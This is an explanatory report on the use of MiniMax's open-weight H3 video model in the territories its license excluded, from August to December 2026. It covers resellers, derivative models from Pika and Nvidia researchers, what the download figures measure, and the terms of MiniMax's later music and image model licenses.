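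Meta's purchase of Manus shows how much further a government can go than MiniMax can. Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for US$2 billion or more. According to 荣智慧, Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported that some of Manus's former investors had bought it back by mid-August. China acted under its rules on foreign investment, not its export catalogue. MiniMax has no comparable power over an American who runs H3 at home.

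The restrictions could also apply together. If the US government banned Chinese models, a Los Angeles studio with a separate license from MiniMax would still need the government's permission to use H3. The studio would also need MiniMax's permission even if the US allowed Chinese models and China approved the export.

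## What happened from mid-August to December 2026

People in the United States and Europe used H3 despite the exclusion. Programmers there adapted the model within days, an American company was selling licenses for it by the end of August, and American researchers and companies published models built on it in the autumn. Some or all of them may have had separate licenses from MiniMax, which are usually private, so their work does not show that anyone broke the standard terms.

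### Early work in the United States and Italy

San Francisco-based Comfy added H3 to ComfyUI on 3 August, as the weights were appearing on Hugging Face. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026), the update included four new components for generating video and sound together, and six ready-made workflows. Three run H3 on the user's own machine. The other three send requests to MiniMax's API, so an American without a separate license could use them without downloading the weights.

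Comfy also repackaged the weights into smaller files by storing most of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 and replacing part of the model with tables of precomputed values.

Comfy probably had the files before the public did, since supporting such a large new model within a day would have been hard. If so, MiniMax let an American company work with the weights before publishing a license that excluded Americans.

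Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger in California, reported on 4 August running H3 on a MacBook Pro, using a conversion for Apple's chips by the group PipeNetwork. Willison asked for a clip of a rainbow-colored skunk leaping over a mossy log in a supermarket, which took just under 45 minutes to generate. Willison found the picture impressive but called the sound "weird speech-like garbage", and blamed this on the prompt, which had not described any audio.

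Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer known as antirez who created the Redis database, wrote h3.c, a program that runs H3 directly on Macs with Apple chips. Zhidongxi mentioned it in November along with FastVideo, an open-source project from the Hao AI Lab at the University of California San Diego. The FastVideo team and its partners made H3 faster by training it to produce a clip with less computation and having it skip calculations that contribute little to the result. They also adapted it to different hardware.

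None of these accounts mentions a separate license, but the people involved may have had one. Ryan Lee had told an applicant that anyone who applied would get access automatically, so a programmer in Sicily or a laboratory in San Diego could have obtained permission by filling in the form. No report describes MiniMax objecting to this work, which helped the company by making H3 easier to run.

### Whether the downloads failed

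Willison's test also suggests that MiniMax did not block downloads. On 4 August, just after Kuai Keji and CBINews reported complaints of failed downloads, Willison published the commands for downloading the model and said they had fetched about 115 gigabytes of files.

Some of those files came from MiniMax's page on Hugging Face, so the page was working. The largest part of the model came from PipeNetwork's compressed copy. PipeNetwork must have obtained the original weights to make that copy, and anyone who could not reach MiniMax's page could have used a copy like it.

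The number of downloads makes a general failure even less likely. By 13 August, Comfy's page for its repackaged files showed 10,365,210 downloads in the previous month, although H3 had been available for only about ten days.

The evidence is clearly against a block on Americans, and against CBINews's headline claim that MiniMax had cancelled the release in Europe and America. Individual downloads may still have failed, since very large files often stall, especially when many people download them at once. A few Americans who had just read about the exclusion could have mistaken such a failure for a block.

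### An American company sells the licenses

Comfy's appointment as reseller at the end of August changed the position of American businesses more than anything else in these months. Four weeks after MiniMax left the United States out of the standard license, they could buy permission from Comfy, a San Francisco company, to use H3 commercially on their own machines. Comfy called itself the "only official reseller", and its product page, *MiniMax H3 is here*, still said so in early November.

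Comfy's Professional plan has a fixed monthly price and covers up to ten users. Its Enterprise plan is an annual agreement with no limit on users, and only this plan includes the undistilled weights. Comfy publishes no prices for either plan and asks buyers to request a quote.

The undistilled weights are worth paying for if a company wants to train H3 further. In *Request for pre-distillation / base H3 weights*, muchov asked MiniMax to release them publicly, saying that the free version worked well for generating video but was "much less suitable for further training".

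Comfy says its licenses are available globally and that buyers may use, sell and ship everything they generate. The license presumably lifts the territorial exclusion, since the promise would otherwise mean little to a studio in Los Angeles, but Comfy's published descriptions do not mention the excluded territories. A buyer in one of them would be wise to have the contract name the country and cover the display of finished clips.

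Comfy sells only commercial licenses, so a business could buy a contract, but an American hobbyist still had to apply to MiniMax and rely on Lee's assurance. Comfy's announcement hides this difference with the claim that open weights let "anyone" download H3 and start creating.

According to ComfyUI Wiki, Comfy defended the arrangement on the grounds that training leading models is expensive and companies such as MiniMax need income from commercial users to pay for the next open model. That is a reasonable argument for charging businesses, but it applies equally to businesses in Japan or Brazil, so it doesn't justify treating Americans differently.

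The arrangement might weaken MiniMax's position in the Hollywood lawsuit, where it had argued that nothing relevant to the case happened in the United States. If Comfy sells H3 licenses to American studios, MiniMax is earning money from the use of the weights there through an American partner. The current complaint concerns Hailuo, so this would matter mainly if the plaintiffs added claims about H3. MiniMax's lawyers presumably considered that risk and decided that licensing identified businesses was safer than granting rights to everyone in the country.

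### Models built on H3

MiniMax also worked directly with fal, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for developers. Their version, H3 Max, generates a five-second clip with sound at 768p in under three seconds, according to 雷峰网. Because the model generates video faster than it plays, people abroad used it for AI livestreams and for an endless TikTok-style feed of generated clips. As a partner in H3 Max, MiniMax clearly approved of fal's involvement.

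Two more American projects followed at the end of October. On 28 October, researchers from Nvidia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a project to increase the resolution of H3's videos, according to 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3* ("Two open-source results in a week as Nvidia and Pika dig deeper into MiniMax H3"). The team is called Efficient-Large-Model.

The project, Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, regenerates low-resolution video at 2K or 4K. Its name resembles that of H3-Regenerate-2K, the module MiniMax had withheld from the August release. Developers who had received only the 768p model could now get higher resolutions without sending footage to MiniMax's servers.

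Pika, a video company in Palo Alto, California, released Pika H3 Flex on 29 October. Video models usually start with random noise and clean it up over many steps. Pika trained H3 further so that it needs only six steps. The model accepts up to 12 reference files, and Pika designed it for professional work such as product films and multi-shot stories, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026).

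Pika divided its product much as MiniMax had. The downloadable weights generate video at 480p or 768p, while Pika's paid API offers 1080p, 2K and 4K, plus separate audio tracks and help with prompts. Pika also warned that the downloadable version might not exactly reproduce its demonstration clips.

#### What is known about their licenses

Zhidongxi is the only source for the claim that these projects involved licenses from MiniMax. It says that "Nvidia and other related projects" involved authorization, and later that the Nvidia team's work with H3 followed a licensing model. It does not give the agreement's price, length, territory or signing date, or say whether MiniMax licensed Nvidia as a company or only the researchers on the project.

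It is less clear whether Pika has a license. The phrase "and other related projects" could include Pika, and the headline says Silicon Valley companies came to MiniMax to discuss licenses, but the article does not say Pika received one. gen-ai.news does not mention a license from MiniMax.

Pika probably has a separate agreement with MiniMax. It is an American company, so the standard license gives it no rights, whatever its revenue. It put "H3" in its product's name and announced the release publicly, which would have been reckless without permission. It would also have needed to deal with MiniMax directly, because Comfy's licenses do not allow buyers to sell access to H3 through an API. However, neither company has published an agreement, so this is an inference from Pika's behavior.

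A license for Pika or Nvidia would not automatically cover the people who download their models, because the H3 license's territorial limits also apply to derivative models. Unless MiniMax agreed otherwise, a developer in Chicago who downloads Pika H3 Flex from an American company's page on an American website still needs separate permission to run it. gen-ai.news told creators and researchers that they could run the weights locally and did not mention the need for permission.

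Video Rebirth, a startup in Singapore, was more careful with HyperFlow, which generates H3 video in eight steps. Near the top of the model page, videorebirth's *hyperflow*, the company warns users that downloading the files means accepting the H3 license, which does not cover the EU, the UK, South Korea or the US without separate authorization from MiniMax. Video Rebirth could build HyperFlow under the standard license because Singapore is inside the permitted territory, but that license did not let it grant rights to users in the excluded places.

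The known commercial projects partly support the commenter who predicted in August that companies would comply and individuals would not bother. Nvidia's project reportedly had a license, fal worked with MiniMax, and Video Rebirth passed the restriction on. But companies that used H3 without permission would have no reason to announce it, so public examples are likely to overstate how well businesses complied.

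### What the download figures measure

MiniMax and its partners published several download totals between August and December:

| When | Downloads | What the figure covers | Derivative models or repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August | 10.4 million | Comfy's repackaged files | Not given |
| Late August | More than 24 million | H3 overall | More than 300 |
| 30 August | Close to 20 million | H3 through Comfy | Not given |
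| 6 December | 205 million | H3 overall | 1,893 |

The December figures come from an event MiniMax held for its partners. DoNews' *MiniMax H3开源视频模型下载量破2.05亿* (2026) ("Downloads of MiniMax's open-source video model H3 pass 205 million") is a short item reporting them, which the site says an AI model wrote automatically. The item does not specify which websites or repositories MiniMax counted. Most of the August downloads seem to have come through Comfy's copy, so the total would be much smaller if MiniMax had counted only its own page.

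DoNews also reported an average of about 26 downloads a second over the previous 30 days. That makes about 2.2 million a day, or 67 million in 30 days, almost a third of the total since August. H3 had averaged about a million downloads a day in its first three weeks or so. The figures are consistent if interest grew during the autumn, which is plausible given the faster versions and the models from Nvidia's researchers and Pika.

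The 205 million downloads are requests for certain files on Hugging Face, so they don't show even roughly how many people use H3. One person can be counted several times by installing the model on two computers, trying another compressed version or running a program that checks whether a file has changed. A company that rents cloud computers may download H3 again every time it starts a new one. On the other hand, nobody counts the copies that colleagues give each other on hard drives.

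The file sizes suggest that most of the counted downloads were not complete copies of H3. The smallest full set of files for ComfyUI is about 40 gigabytes. At 26 full sets a second, the servers would have had to send roughly a terabyte of H3 every second for a month. The total much more likely consists largely of single files and repeated requests.

The count of derivative repositories includes more than new models. A repository is a published folder of files that may contain a new model, a small add-on for one visual style or the original weights in another format. For example, Hugging Face lists Comfy's repackaged files as derived from H3, although Comfy changed mainly their format and size. Still, the count rose from about 300 to 1,893 in a little over three months. Each repository takes some effort to publish, so the increase shows that developers kept working on H3.

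None of the totals is broken down by country, so they can't show how much people used H3 in the excluded territories. H3 was available under the standard license to most of the world, including China, India, Japan and Brazil. Those countries could account for nearly all the downloads, or Americans could account for half of them.

Even a breakdown of downloads by country would show only where the computer was, so a Brazilian company renting a server in Virginia would appear as an American download. It would also not show who had a separate license. MiniMax could address that by publishing the number of licenses it had granted in each territory. DoNews reported that more than 100 universities and laboratories around the world had used H3 for research, but did not name them or say where they were.

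The named projects are therefore better evidence than the totals. They show that people in the United States and Italy were working with H3, but not how many others were.

### Music 3.0 and H3-Image

After H3, MiniMax released the weights of a music generator, Music 3.0, on 13 August and an image generator and editor, H3-Image, on 10 November. The company seems to have excluded the four territories from only one of the two licenses, which gives some idea of what it was trying to protect itself from.

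The evidence is firmer for H3-Image, whose license excludes the same four places as H3's, EconoTimes reported. As with H3, people elsewhere can download the weights from Hugging Face or pay to use the model through the API. MiniMax lists the terms on its model page as the "MiniMax H3-Image Community License Agreement", so the company wrote a separate license for this model and kept the exclusion.

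Music 3.0 reportedly excludes no territories. The main evidence on its terms is a summary on Comfy's help page, which describes the same revenue threshold as H3's but doesn't mention any territorial exclusions.

Comfy's silence is weak evidence on its own, because the same help page doesn't mention H3's exclusion either. Some people had also mistakenly believed that Music 3.0 was under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Comfy corrects this belief, as that license applies to Qwen3-8B, the language model MiniMax started from. An American company should therefore check the definition of "territory" in the license itself before relying on Music 3.0.

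Assuming that Music 3.0 has no exclusion, MiniMax seems to have been concerned about the Hollywood lawsuit it was already fighting, rather than American copyright claims in general. The studios are suing over pictures and video of their characters, and H3-Image can draw Darth Vader while Music 3.0 cannot. If MiniMax had been worried about American copyright claims more broadly, it would have had good reason to exclude the United States from the music license too, since the major record companies had sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024.

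The evidence for the regulatory explanation is more mixed. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated sound as well as images and video, and South Korea's labelling rules also cover more than video. Labelling rules alone would therefore give MiniMax the same reason to withhold Music 3.0. Rules on likeness better explain why the two models are treated differently, because a picture can place a real person in a scene that never happened, but they don't explain it completely, since a song can imitate a singer's voice.

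The music license also makes it less likely that MiniMax copied the exclusion from Tencent without thinking. MiniMax released Music 3.0 11 days after the H3 license took effect, and Comfy's summary shows that the two licenses share the revenue threshold, the duty to credit the model and the requirement for safeguards. MiniMax's lawyers probably worked from the same text both times. If so, MiniMax must have removed the territorial clause for music and, three months later, decided to keep it for images.

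Neither release supports the idea that MiniMax was retaliating against the United States. A company that wanted to punish Americans would be unlikely to have given them a music model less than two weeks later. MiniMax also published the weights of both models, which makes a general retreat from openness less likely. However, H3-Image shows that the restriction was more than a temporary measure for one difficult launch.

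The commercial explanation also looks somewhat weaker. Comfy sells licenses for H3 and MiniMax's music models under one agreement, so MiniMax could have used a territorial exclusion in the music license to send American music companies to the same sales page. It might have thought that video customers would pay more and music customers would not, but neither license shows that.

MiniMax could also find paying customers without excluding anyone by country. 雷峰网 reports that the license for MiniMax's M3 language model requires businesses with revenue below US$20 million to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send the company a single notice. The site notes that this gives MiniMax a list of potential customers even when they do not need authorization. H3's application form produces a similar list, but only after the license has denied applicants the right to use the model.

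### The H3 license since August

MiniMax does not appear to have changed the territorial exclusion in the H3 license. Video Rebirth's page for HyperFlow still listed all four territories in September, and Zhidongxi wrote on 4 November that the license did not cover them. The Zhidongxi article also gave the same revenue threshold and attribution requirement as in August.

No later report describes a change to the license terms. MiniMax had promised to announce any new terms, and DoNews's account of the December partner event mentions none. In early December, someone in Germany or the United States who wanted to run H3 therefore still needed a separate license, as they had at release.

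Businesses had an easier route than in August because they could buy a license through Comfy, but much less had changed for individuals. MiniMax has not published how many applications it received through its own form, how many it approved or whether it refused anyone, so Lee's remark about automatic access remains the best available guide to how it treats applicants.
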